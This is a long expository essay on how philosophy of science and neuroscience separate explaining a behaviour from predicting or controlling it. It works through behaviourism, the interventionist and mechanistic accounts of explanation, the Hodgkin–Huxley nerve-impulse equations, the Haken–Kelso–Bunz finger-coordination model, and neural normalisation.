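# Explanation, prediction and control in the study of minds, and what it takes to explain a behaviour

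## What explaining, predicting and controlling a behaviour mean

People who study minds have three main aims: to explain why a person, animal or machine behaves as it does, to predict what it will do, and to control its behaviour. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for more than a century over which aim should come first and what an explanation has to contain. The argument now extends to artificial neural networks, particularly language models, which are programs that generate text and will give an account of why they did something when asked.

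To predict a behaviour is to say correctly, on any basis, what a system will do. The behaviour can also be in the past. Gessell, Stanley and colleagues, in *Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, count any claim as a prediction if nobody has yet settled its truth by a more direct method, so a doctor can predict what a scan taken yesterday will show. To control a behaviour is to bring about a chosen state or action by acting on the system. Explanation is harder to define, and no definition is accepted by everyone. At the least, an explanation answers a question about why something happened or how something works. Philosophers call exactly what is to be explained the explanandum.

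A drug for Parkinson's disease shows how something can predict an outcome without explaining or controlling it. In Parkinson's, neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine die, and patients develop tremor, stiffness and slowness. The brain converts the drug L-DOPA into dopamine, which eases these symptoms. L-DOPA can also cause headaches and involuntary movements. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an article on what neuroscience and machine learning have recently borrowed from each other, points out that an algorithm might therefore use these side effects to predict whether a patient's symptoms will ease. But treating the headache with a painkiller should not bring the symptoms back, because the headache does not cause the improvement.

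In symbols, let S stand for the side effects and R for the relief. Prediction requires only that R be likelier among patients with S than among patients without it:

P(R | S) > P(R | not S).

Controlling R by way of S requires something else. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, write do(S) for the case in which someone brings S about instead of merely observing it. In the L-DOPA example

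P(R | do(S)) = P(R | do(not S)),

so anyone who tries to change the relief by changing the side effects will fail. An intervention, in the sense that matters here, is a change to one factor alone, and the word "alone" carries a good deal of weight. A doctor can also reduce the involuntary movements by lowering the dose of L-DOPA, and then the stiffness may well come back. That does not show that the movements were producing the relief, since the lower dose changed the dopamine too.

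One way to reconcile prediction and explanation is to treat a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes on the system. An article in The Transmitter attributes this idea to current thinking in statistics and machine learning. It accepts the condition as necessary but not sufficient, because researchers still have to measure and manipulate the system's parts to learn which predictions hold, and why. The history of L-DOPA fits this view. Physicians first tried the drug in Parkinson's patients after Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz found, in 1960, that the brains of people who had died with the disease contained very little dopamine. In this case explanation came before control, but the order can be reversed. Psychiatrists have used lithium against mania since 1949 and still disagree about how it works.

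### Prediction and control first: Watson and Skinner

The psychologist John B. Watson made the best-known case for leaving explanation of the inner life aside. In 1913 most of his colleagues studied consciousness through introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own sensations. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, complained that when somebody failed to reproduce a result, introspective psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have blamed the apparatus. They also could not agree on how many colour sensations there are. He proposed that psychology drop consciousness and make "the prediction and control of behavior" its theoretical goal. In a finished psychology, one could work out the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response.

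In his own example, a study of birds at Tortugas, he reared chicks by hand to separate habit from heredity. He could control the adults' reactions only to a degree, by using the nest and the egg or young as stimuli. But his "final reason" for wanting accurate knowledge of stimuli and responses was to learn how to control behaviour.

B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist of the next generation, praised Watson's opening lines as "carefully written sentences" (the remark is reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*). Skinner's basic experiment put a rat in a box with a bar that released a food pellet. The rat came to press the bar more often, and if food followed only when a light was on, it came to press only then. From such experiments he developed what he called functional analysis, which means finding the outside conditions (present stimuli, past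 rewards, hours without food) on which a behaviour depends. He thought that stating these dependencies explained the behaviour, and that talk of what the animal thinks or wants added nothing.

Critics reply that behaviour depends on how the organism represents its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of someone who has long been rewarded for pointing at ice cream. That history has no effect if she does not see that the thing in front of her is ice cream, or if she wants to hide that it is. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) argued that even prediction would normally require knowledge of an organism's internal structure. Skinner had proposed that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the canvas. Chomsky pointed out that the viewer might as easily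 have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low or reminded them of a camping trip. Skinner could name a property that controlled each remark, but only after hearing it. A theory that identifies the stimulus from the response cannot be used to predict or control what the speaker will say.

Skinner accepted that inner states exist but argued that psychology can explain behaviour without appealing to them. In a 1953 passage, excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, he observed that being told to make an animal thirsty so that it will drink is no help unless one is also told how to make it thirsty. Once one knows how, the thirst seems an unnecessary extra step. He also regarded mental activity as behaviour that itself needs explaining, so a psychologist who stops there still has that activity to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia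 of Philosophy quotes a third argument, about causal chains. Suppose that the environment E lawfully determines a state of the nervous system N, and that N lawfully determines the behaviour B. Then N = f(E) and B = g(N), so B = g(f(E)), and a law connects the environment to the behaviour directly. Facts about N may help us understand that law but cannot change it.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show how to find the combined function. If the organism's own contribution is complicated, as Chomsky thought it plainly was for speech, the relation between a lifetime of stimuli and the next sentence may be practically impossible to discover by recording stimuli and sentences. Knowing N also provides a second place to intervene. A physician who gives L-DOPA changes the state of the brain while the patient's surroundings and history stay the same. Skinner allowed for some of this. In a passage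 reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 6*, he wrote that there are gaps between a reward on one day and stronger behaviour on the next, and that only the methods of physiology can fill them. His complaint therefore holds against a thirst inferred from the drinking it is supposed to explain, but has much less force against an inner state that someone can measure or change independently.

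### Three accounts of explanation

While behaviourism dominated American psychology, philosophers of science were tying explanation closely to prediction. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the deductive-nomological model (from *nomos*, Greek for law). On this model, we explain an event by deducing a statement of it from true premises, which include at least one general law and the particular conditions at the time. An astronomer explains a planet's position tonight by deriving it from earlier observations and the laws of motion. Gessell and colleagues, who recount this history, stress that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure on this model, a consequence Hempel and Oppenheim embraced. The astronomer's derivation is a prediction if made before looking at the planet and an explanation if made afterwards. If this were right, little would remain of the dispute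 over aims, since a science that predicted from laws would already be explaining.

The counterexample that did most damage concerns a flagpole. Let the sun stand at an angle θ above the horizon and the shadow measure s metres. Light travels in straight lines, so the height of the pole is

h = s tan θ.

If the sun is at 45 degrees and the shadow is 10 metres long, we can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. The premises are true, one of them is a law, and the deduction is valid, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. The pole is that high because somebody built it that way. Rearranging the equation as s = h / tan θ lets us deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, and this deduction does explain its conclusion. The same equation therefore allows deductions in both directions, but only one of them is an explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon added a case about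 relevance, which also satisfies the model but explains nothing. In his example, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and it follows that John Jones does not become pregnant.

James Woodward's interventionist account, set out in full in 2003, handles both cases in terms of what depends on what. As Thompson summarises it in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, to explain something is to show how it would change under various conditions, and so answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by sloping the ground leaves the pole as it was. John Jones would still not become pregnant if his pills were taken away. On this account, explanations can also differ in depth, because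 one may answer more of these questions than another. A trial that assigns doses of L-DOPA at random shows that relief depends on the dose, which on Woodward's view is already a causal explanation, though a shallow one that leaves open how the drug works.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver centred their 2000 account of explanation on that "how". They held that to explain a phenomenon is to describe its mechanism, meaning the parts and activities whose organisation lets them produce it together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates why organisation matters by contrasting a heap of sand, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains however they are arranged, with a mantel clock, whose pieces keep time only in the right places and order. For L-DOPA, the mechanism is roughly as follows. The drug passes from the blood into the brain, which dopamine itself cannot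 do. An enzyme there turns it into dopamine, neurons release the dopamine, and receptors on other cells respond. A description like this suggests interventions that the dose trial never would. The same enzyme converts much of the drug elsewhere in the body before it can reach the brain, so doctors give L-DOPA with a second drug that blocks the enzyme outside the brain.

The mechanistic and interventionist accounts conflict less than they may seem to. Many mechanists use Woodward's idea to say what it is for one part to affect another, and Craver and Siegel (2024), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that treating the two accounts as opposed hides questions worth researching. The accounts differ mainly over cases in which somebody knows what a behaviour depends on but knows nothing about the parts. Woodward can accept such knowledge as explanatory, while a strict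 mechanist will regard it as a sketch at best. Some mechanists also require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to real components.

### Whether explanation should come first

Craver is the clearest advocate of putting explanation ahead of prediction and control, and much of his work shows how a model can be accurate without explaining. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) imagines a neuron C that drives two others, A and B, which have no influence on each other. A model could predict A's activity well from B's without including C, which causes both, just as a drug's side effects can predict relief. Brain imaging is a real example of prediction without explanation. Researchers infer that a region is active from the oxygen in its blood, although the activity causes the change in blood flow.

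A scientist who gets good predictions of A from B might insist that the model does explain A. Craver saw that more examples would not settle this, so he gave a practical argument in an earlier paper, *When mechanistic models explain*. He argues that explanatory models are more useful for control, because someone who knows why a regularity holds also knows something about when it will fail. His evidence includes Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When Povinelli placed the peanut beside a trap in the floor of the tube, only three of seven animals learned to push from the end that avoided it. He then turned the tube over, so that the trap lay harmlessly on top, and they kept choosing the same end. Craver takes this to show that they had learned a rule without understanding the causes behind it. That may be so, but the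 test with the inverted tube is weak evidence, since the old rule still delivered the peanut and an animal that understood the trap perfectly would have had no reason to change.

Oddly, this defence recommends explanation partly as a means to control, which was Watson's ultimate reason for doing psychology. Craver and Watson disagree more about how to achieve control than about whether to pursue it, so whether studying mechanisms is always the best way to achieve it is an empirical question.

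Gessell and colleagues doubt that predicting and controlling a system requires knowing its mechanism. They point to models that represent a system as a network of points and links, without describing what the points are made of. One group of researchers used only the positions of computer scientists in a network of co-authors to predict which papers would be among the most cited tenth after five years. About 60 per cent of the papers they picked were, compared with about 10 per cent expected from guessing. In networks of sexual contacts, a few people have very many partners, and some of them link groups that are otherwise separate. A health service with little money can aim its advice at those people. Gessell and colleagues think this would work even for an alien species whose biology nobody knew. They conclude that good prediction ought to be a central goal of neuroscience in its own right,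 whether or not it comes with an account of the mechanism.

The citation example supports them. The disease example supports them less than they suggest, because the advice is only worth giving if infection travels along the links, and that is a causal claim, though a minimal one. Woodward would count that claim as a small piece of explanation. The example does show that useful control can require knowing far less than the mechanism.

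Others decline to rank the aims. *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022) treats predictive models as tools for helping people make decisions, and proposes judging each model by its purpose, which depends on the research question and social setting. A court assessing whether an offender will reoffend and a laboratory studying how memory works can reasonably want different things from a model. Thompson, a neuroscientist, lists understanding, explanation, truth, prediction, control and remediation among the possible goals of science. She also doubts that any one theory of explanation will cover all of neuroscience, since some problems may be close to physics and others close to psychology. She suggests fitting theories of explanation to classes of similar phenomena.

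### What "why did it do that?" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the question itself. Thompson notes that an explanation concerns a particular phenomenon, so "explaining the brain" can only be shorthand for many separate tasks. Even a single act by a single animal can require several explanations.

In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen sorted these questions into four kinds. He studied, for example, black-headed gulls, which nest on the ground and, some time after a chick hatches, pick up the empty shell and drop it away from the nest. The first question is what causes the act now, and the answer includes the sight of the broken shell and the state of the brooding bird's nervous system. The second is how the behaviour develops in an individual, for instance whether a young gull has to learn what a shell looks like. The third is what good it does. Tinbergen's group laid out eggs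 with broken shells at various distances and found that crows took more of the eggs that had a shell close by. The fourth is how the behaviour evolved, which related species can help show. Kittiwakes, for example, are gulls that nest on cliff ledges few predators can reach, and they leave their shells where they are. The four kinds of answer are compatible, so tracing every neuron involved would not show that predation by crows is irrelevant.

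The question about present causes can be divided further. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that researchers describe any information-processing system at three levels: the function it computes, the step-by-step procedure it uses, and the physical hardware that carries out the procedure. A device that Craver mentions for another purpose illustrates these levels. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, because log(ab) = log a + log b and sliding one stick along the other adds the logarithms. Somebody multiplying with pencil and paper computes the same function on different hardware and by a different procedure, working through digits and carrying. A model of human arithmetic based on the sticks would get the function right but the procedure and hardware wrong. Marr thought researchers could study the function largely independently of the hardware. The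 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that others, including Gualtiero Piccinini, insist on checking accounts of the function against what is known about the lower levels.

A question about why something happened can also be ambiguous because people usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. The answer depends on the alternative they have in mind, so the same act can need different explanations. The crows are the reason the gull removes the shell rather than leaving it. Tinbergen suggested that it waits for a while rather than removing the shell at once because neighbouring gulls will swallow a newly hatched chick while it is still wet, so a parent does better to stay until the chick has dried. Similarly, if a patient on L-DOPA improves and a patient on a placebo does not, the drug accounts for the difference. If she improves more than another patient on the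 same dose, the drug cannot account for that, and the explanation must be a difference between the two patients, such as how many of their dopamine neurons have survived.

Craver grants that the conversation determines what people want explained and how much detail they need, but holds that whether a given factor is relevant is then a fact about the world. The gull's neighbours are relevant to the delay whether or not anyone has thought of them, so explanation is not just a matter of taste. Human behaviour can also be given a reasons explanation, which cites what someone wanted or believed. Philosophers disagree about whether this is one more description of causes.

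### The explanation and the person explaining

The word "explain" can also refer either to producing something or to telling people about it, and the difference matters a great deal when the system under study can talk. Craver illustrates it with a neuroscience teacher named Jon and the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. It is correct to say that Jon explains the action potential, and also that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it, but absurd to say that Jon and the ions explain it together. Jon tells a class about the pulse, whereas the ions produce it and would do so even if nobody had ever found out. Craver distinguishes two further uses, for a text or model that carries the information and for the mental picture of someone who understands it, but he cares mainly about the difference between the causes and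 everything that people say, write or think about them.

Some philosophers object to calling the causes themselves explanations. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen hold that explaining is a cognitive activity that uses representations of mechanisms, not the mechanisms in the world. This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation". Craver's underlying point holds either way, because the lecture is judged against the causes and not the other way round. If Jon teaches that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, his students will not know why nerve cells fire, however well he teaches it and however accurately they repeat it in the exam.

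Jon can also fail by giving a true account in terms his students cannot follow. Explaining something therefore requires both accuracy about the causes and intelligibility to the audience, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. Jon can test his students' understanding by asking them new questions, such as what would happen to the pulse with less sodium outside the cell. Their feeling of having understood is not a reliable guide, since, as Craver puts it in a line that Thompson quotes, "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". To check the account itself, he has to examine the cell. Similarly, someone who explains her own behaviour sincerely, fluently and convincingly may still be wrong about what actually moved her.

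## Equations for the nerve impulse and for moving fingers

Philosophers often test accounts of explanation on the action potential, or nerve impulse, because physiologists could calculate its course accurately well before they knew which molecules produce it. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside, with most of the sodium outside and most of the potassium inside. During an impulse, the inside swings to roughly 35 millivolts positive and back within a few thousandths of a second.

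Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, worked out the calculation for the squid giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre across, wide enough to hold an electrode along its length. Their main tool was the voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that sets the voltage across the membrane to a chosen value and holds it there. The current the circuit supplies is a measure of the current crossing the membrane. They distinguished the sodium current from the potassium current by replacing sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, which hardly crosses the membrane. They fitted equations to these records and then tested whether the equations would reproduce a pulse.

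### The Hodgkin–Huxley equation

They treated the membrane as an electrical circuit with four routes for current. The total current through a square centimetre is

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L),

where V is the voltage measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does, and C is its capacitance. The second is the potassium current. It equals a conductance (how easily the ions cross) multiplied by a driving force, V − V_K, where V_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move either way. The constant g_K is the largest conductance the membrane can have for potassium, and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at the moment. The third term is built in the same way for sodium, with the fraction m³h. The last is a small leak of chloride and other ions, whose conductance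 stays the same.

Everything of interest happens in n, m and h, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Each obeys a rule of the form

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

in which α and β depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, n settles at α/(α + β). For potassium at rest the fitted curves give α = 0.058 and β = 0.125 per millisecond, so n settles near 0.32, and n⁴ is about 0.01. The membrane then passes potassium at one per cent of its maximum. If the clamp holds the inside 100 millivolts higher, α becomes 0.90 and β 0.036, n settles at 0.96, and the conductance rises to about 86 per cent. The sodium variable m also rises with voltage, but much faster, while h falls.

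These differences in timing produce the pulse. A small shock raises V, m climbs, and sodium enters, which raises V further and lets in still more sodium. Then h falls, which stops the sodium from entering, and n rises, so potassium leaves and V drops back. For some milliseconds afterwards n is still high and h still low, so a second shock has little or no effect.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to match the shape of the records. When the clamp raised the voltage, the potassium conductance rose after a delay, but when the clamp restored the voltage, the conductance began to fall at once. A fourth power reproduces both features, because (1 − exp(−t))⁴ starts almost flat, whereas (exp(−t))⁴ = exp(−4t) falls straight away. They noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but decided that the improvement wasn't worth the complication. They worked out α and β from the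 clamp records at each voltage, pooled the results from several axons after correcting them to 6 °C, and chose simple curves that passed close to the points. For sodium they used two variables because these were easier to apply than a single variable with a more complicated rule.

None of this fitting used a travelling pulse. To get one, Hodgkin and Huxley added the current that flows along the inside of the fibre from one patch to the next, and then had to guess the speed. If the guess was too low, the calculated voltage ran off towards infinity in one direction, and if it was too high, in the other. Only the right speed brought the voltage back to rest after the pulse. That speed is

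√(Ka / 2RC),

where K is a constant found by this trial and error (10,470 per second), a is the fibre's radius (0.0238 centimetres), R is the resistance of its contents (35.4 ohm centimetres) and C is one microfarad per square centimetre. The answer is 18.8 metres per second. On the same fibre they had measured 21.2, so the calculation was about 11 per cent too low.

The equations also gave the shape of the pulse, its threshold, the period of unresponsiveness and the pulse that sometimes follows when an experimenter switches off an inward current, although none had been used to set the constants. But the calculated peaks were too sharp, and the calculated exchange of potassium was too large, a discrepancy Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

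### What the good fit left open

Hodgkin and Huxley described a possible mechanism behind n⁴ and m³h. In it, potassium could pass through the membrane when four particles were all in the right place. If each is there with probability n, all four are there with probability n⁴. Likewise, m³h suggests three particles that admit sodium and a fourth that can block it. But they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", and thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the pulse equally well.

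Hodgkin and Huxley's original theory was that a negatively charged molecule carried sodium ions across the membrane one at a time. A curve calculated from this theory agreed reasonably well with the measured currents, but the theory also required a large outward current before the inward one. They looked for this outward current, found no sign of one large enough, and dropped the theory.

Craver quotes the warning and concludes that the equations do not explain the action potential. He compares n, m and h to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, which give the planets' positions but don't correspond to anything in the sky. Hodgkin and Huxley also knew that the pulse consists of ions crossing a membrane whose permeability changes, and Craver accepts that this background knowledge explains something. He calls it a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism with gaps in it. Words like "activate"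 and "encode" often hide such gaps, because a writer can use them to name a job without saying what does it or how. The gap in 1952 was what made the membrane let sodium and potassium through.

In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that the ions pass through protein pores with gates, called channels. Hille recalled that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who said "channel" to declare that the word implied nothing about mechanism. Biochemists later isolated the proteins and worked out their sequences, and physiologists recorded the current through single channels. Craver thinks the sketch became an explanation at this point. He also points to an experiment the discovery made possible. A ball on the end of a protein chain swings into the sodium channel and plugs it, so an experimenter can stop the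 plugging by cutting the chain, which nobody could have thought of doing by studying the variable h.

This is good evidence that the channels added something, but it doesn't show that the 1952 work explained as little as Craver suggests. His quotation stops just before Hodgkin and Huxley say they consider it established that voltage-driven changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had calculated. They could explain why the voltage rises sharply and falls back, given how the permeability changes, but not why the permeability changes as it does.

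Craver also argues that an equation has no causal direction of its own, since it can be rearranged, as with the flagpole and its shadow. That is true of the equation alone, but Hodgkin and Huxley had evidence about direction because they set the voltage with the clamp and the permeability changed in response. They also checked that the voltage, rather than the current, controlled the permeability. When they lowered the sodium outside the fibre enough to reverse the sodium current, the current still followed the same time course.

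Hodgkin and Huxley argued from their measurements that some part of the membrane must move and must carry a large charge, although *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* describes their model as free of any commitment to the structures behind the changes in permeability. Sodium conductance grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 4 millivolts, whereas at room temperature the share of singly charged particles on one side of a membrane changes by that factor only every 25 millivolts. A particle that accounted for the measured steepness would therefore need roughly six charges (25/4). Hodgkin and Huxley could not detect the small current that this movement should cause, but Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla recorded it in 1973. Finding the moving part took much longer, as *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* recounts.

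Two philosophers have argued that the model was explanatory from the start, for opposite reasons. Marcel Weber holds that physical laws provide the explanation. Ohm's law relates current to voltage, the Nernst equation gives values like V_K from ion concentrations, and the details of the nerve cell only supply the conditions to which the laws apply. This accounts well for the driving forces in the equation but badly for n, m and h, which don't follow from any law of physics. Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the time course of the conductances from first principles, and fitted curves instead. Craver objected to an earlier version of Weber's view, arguing that a regularity can support claims about what would have happened and still not explain it. For example, if the barometer were falling, a storm would be on its way, but the barometer does not cause the storm.

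Arnon Levy thinks that leaving out the molecules was a strength. He takes the model to explain the behaviour of a whole stretch of membrane as the combined effect of many small events, whatever each event consists of. The 1952 paper gives him some support, because it argues that sodium crosses at sparse patches, with many ions passing at each. Levy still considers the explanation mechanistic, so he and Craver disagree about how much detail a mechanism requires. Levy seems right about the shape of the pulse, which depends on the total conductance of each kind and its timing, but the missing details are needed to work out what a mutation or a poison will do to the pulse.

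### The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model

The other equation in this dispute refers to no part of the body, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley's refers to ions and a membrane. In experiments published in 1981, Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. They could do this steadily in two patterns, which Povich describes in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*. In the mirror pattern both fingers point inwards and then outwards, and in the alternating pattern both point left and then right, as windscreen wipers do. When the metronome sped up past a certain rate, people who had begun with the alternating pattern switched to the mirror pattern without meaning to, and they did not switch back when it slowed down. People who had begun with the mirror pattern kept it at every speed.

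Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, modelled the switch. Their model has a single variable, φ, for how far apart the two fingers are in their cycles. In the mirror pattern φ = 0, and in the alternating pattern φ = π, which is half a cycle. It changes according to

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive numbers. Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so fingers in exactly either pattern would stay in it. Real movements are never exact, so the question is whether a small error shrinks or grows.

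Suppose the fingers are alternating with a small error ε, so that φ = π + ε. Then sin φ = −sin ε, which is nearly −ε, and sin 2φ = sin 2ε, which is nearly 2ε. Putting these into the equation gives

dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = (a − 4b)ε,

and therefore ε(t) = ε(0) exp((a − 4b)t). The error dies away if 4b is larger than a, and grows if 4b is smaller. The alternating pattern is therefore stable only while b/a is above 0.25. Near the mirror pattern the same steps give dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, so there an error always dies away. Once b/a falls below 0.25, the mirror pattern is the only stable one left.

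To connect this to the experiment, Haken, Kelso and Bunz added the assumption that b/a falls as the fingers move faster, which does not follow from the equation for φ. The critical rate is then the one at which b/a reaches 0.25. When the fingers slow down, alternation becomes stable again, but nothing pushes people who are already in the mirror pattern out of it.

Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, acknowledge that the model deserves little credit for producing a switch, because it was built to produce one. They put more weight on what it predicts just before the switch. With a = 1 and b/a at 0.5, an error in the alternating pattern shrinks at a rate of 1 and takes 2.3 units of time to fall to a tenth of its size. When b/a is 0.3, the rate is only 0.2 and the same recovery takes 11.5 units. Someone nudged out of alternation should therefore take longer to recover as the critical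 rate approaches, and the timing should become more erratic. Kelso, John Scholz and others found both effects. Fuchs and Kelso contrast this with the theory that the brain stores movements as programs and swaps one for another at a set speed, like an automatic gearbox. That theory gives no reason to expect recovery to slow before the switch.

The switch also occurs between people. Schmidt, Carello and Turvey (1990), in *Phase Transitions and Critical Fluctuations in the Visual Coordination of Rhythmic Movements*, had pairs of people coordinate their swinging legs by watching each other. As they sped up, alternation became less stable and they switched to swinging their legs together. No nerve joins one person's leg to another's, so whatever the two cases have in common must be fairly abstract. But the law has odd limits. A person's legs keep alternating from a walk to a sprint. Finger movements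 also get smaller as they get faster, and *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips* lists this among the facts the model was meant to reproduce. The equation for φ doesn't include the size of the movements, so Haken, Kelso and Bunz needed further equations for each finger.

### Whether the variables must stand for parts

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein think such a model explains the phenomenon it describes. In a 2008 passage that Ross quotes in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), they say a model explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Chemero later wrote with Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey that dynamical explanations, which use equations for how a system changes over time, resemble Hempel's deductions from laws.

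Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, reply that this confuses explanation with prediction. Under their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables to causal relations between those components. The finger equation does badly on both conditions. Its φ describes the pattern that needs explaining, and nobody has identified a nerve or muscle whose properties are a and b. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the equation is a compact description of how people move their fingers.

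Part of their case rests on the barometer and flagpole examples. Nolen (2013), in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, doubts that we can learn much from such everyday correlations about a scientific model that predicts new data. More importantly, speeding up the metronome makes people switch finger movements, whereas pushing down a barometer's needle does not bring rain. The finger model therefore captures something that an experimenter can use for control, and on Woodward's view it explains the switch, though not very deeply. Craver grants much the same about Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends on entering glass. He says the law shows what the angle depends on but not why light bends at all.

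A mechanist can therefore admit that the finger equation answers some questions and still object that it leaves others unanswered. It doesn't show which connections in the brain to damage, or which muscles to weaken, to abolish the switch. Słowiński, Al-Ramadhani and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2020), in *Neurologically Motivated Coupling Functions in Models of Motor Coordination*, began to fill this gap. They joined two of the model's oscillators, one for each finger, by a link designed with the nervous system in mind, including delays and feedback, and looked for the conditions under which movements shrink and alternation becomes unstable. Such a model suggests where to intervene, since it includes delays and signals that physiologists can try to measure.

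Povich adds that mechanists don't object to the mathematics itself. Differential equations are one way of presenting information, and an explanation that uses them can still be about a mechanism, as with the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

It is unclear how strict the requirement is. Ross quotes a passage in which Kaplan asks only that at least one variable correspond to an identifiable part, and at least one dependency to a causal relation. The Hodgkin–Huxley equation met that standard in 1952, because C is the capacitance of the membrane and the voltage does control the flow of sodium. Kaplan and Craver add that an explanation improves as it includes more of the relevant detail, which would make the equation a poor explanation in 1952 and a better one after the discovery of channels. That is more plausible than saying it explained nothing. Researchers who use artificial neural networks as models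 of the brain have since proposed a revised requirement.

### One model for many neurons

Ross's counterexample starts from an experiment that Hodgkin published in 1948. He passed steady currents into single nerve fibres from crabs and found that they responded differently. Class I fibres fired very slowly when the current was weak and sped up smoothly as it grew. Class II fibres fired only once the current reached a certain strength, and then at a fairly high rate that changed little. Researchers have since found class I behaviour in rats, in crustaceans and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their molecules. There are more than a hundred kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of channel. Ross asks why cells with such different molecules behave alike.

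Her answer relies on a theorem that Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell published in 1986. It concerns all models in which a neuron goes from rest to repeated firing in one particular way, and shows that each can be transformed into the same equation:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r.

Here θ is a position on a circle that runs through rest, threshold, spike and recovery, and r is the input. One full turn is one pulse. If r is negative, θ has a stable resting point where the right-hand side is zero, and the neuron stays silent. At r = 0 this point merges with an unstable one, and for positive r neither exists, so θ keeps going round. Each turn then takes π/√r, so the firing rate is √r/π. The rate rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin saw in class I fibres, and doubles when r quadruples.

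θ describes what the whole cell is doing, and r describes the input it receives. Neither stands for a part of a neuron, so Ross concludes that the model fails the mapping requirement. Adding detail would make the model worse, because a model that included the channels of a rat neuron would no longer apply to the crab. She argues that the model still explains the behaviour if the explanation includes the steps that lead to it from the detailed models, because those steps show which differences between the cells don't affect the behaviour. She takes this idea from Robert Batterman, who calls such cases minimal-model explanations. He distinguishes the question of why something happens in one system from why it happens in many unlike systems.

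Kaplan and Craver had argued that pointing to other systems that behave similarly does not explain the original behaviour, and only shows that the others need explaining too. This does not answer Ross, because she wants to explain the similarity itself. Mechanists can answer her better with the distinction Povich draws between a sketch, which leaves out things that matter, and a schema, which leaves out only what is irrelevant to the type of mechanism it describes. The detailed models behind Ross's example all contain something that drives the voltage up and something slower that brings it back down. Many different sets of channels can produce these two effects, so the neurons may share a mechanism when it is described abstractly.

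The theorem shows that any neuron which starts firing in the specified way must behave like the simple model, but it does not show why so many real neurons start firing that way. A mechanist could explain this, but would have to go back to the channels, or to whatever in evolution and development keeps their numbers in balance. Still, the theorem gives a reason to ignore most of the differences between a crab's neuron and a rat's, which a full list of the channels in each would not do. Ross is right that this is explanatory, but whether it is also non-mechanistic depends on how abstract a mechanism can be.

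### Normalisation

Mazviita Chirimuuta's example is a piece of arithmetic that turns up all over the brain. In normalisation, a neuron's response is its own input divided by the combined activity of a group of neurons around it. A common version is

R = D² / (s² + sum of all the D²),

where D is the input to a neuron, the sum runs over the whole group, including the neuron itself, and s is a constant. Take s = 1 and a group of two. If our neuron has an input of 3 and its neighbour has none, R = 9/10, or 0.9. If the neighbour also receives 3, R falls to 9/19, or 0.47, although the first neuron's own input has not changed. Doubling that input with the neighbour silent raises R only from 0.9 to 0.97. Cells in the visual cortex behave in both ways. Their responses level off as a pattern of stripes gets stronger, and drop when the experimenter lays a second set of stripes across the first, even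 if the second set on its own would not have excited the cell.

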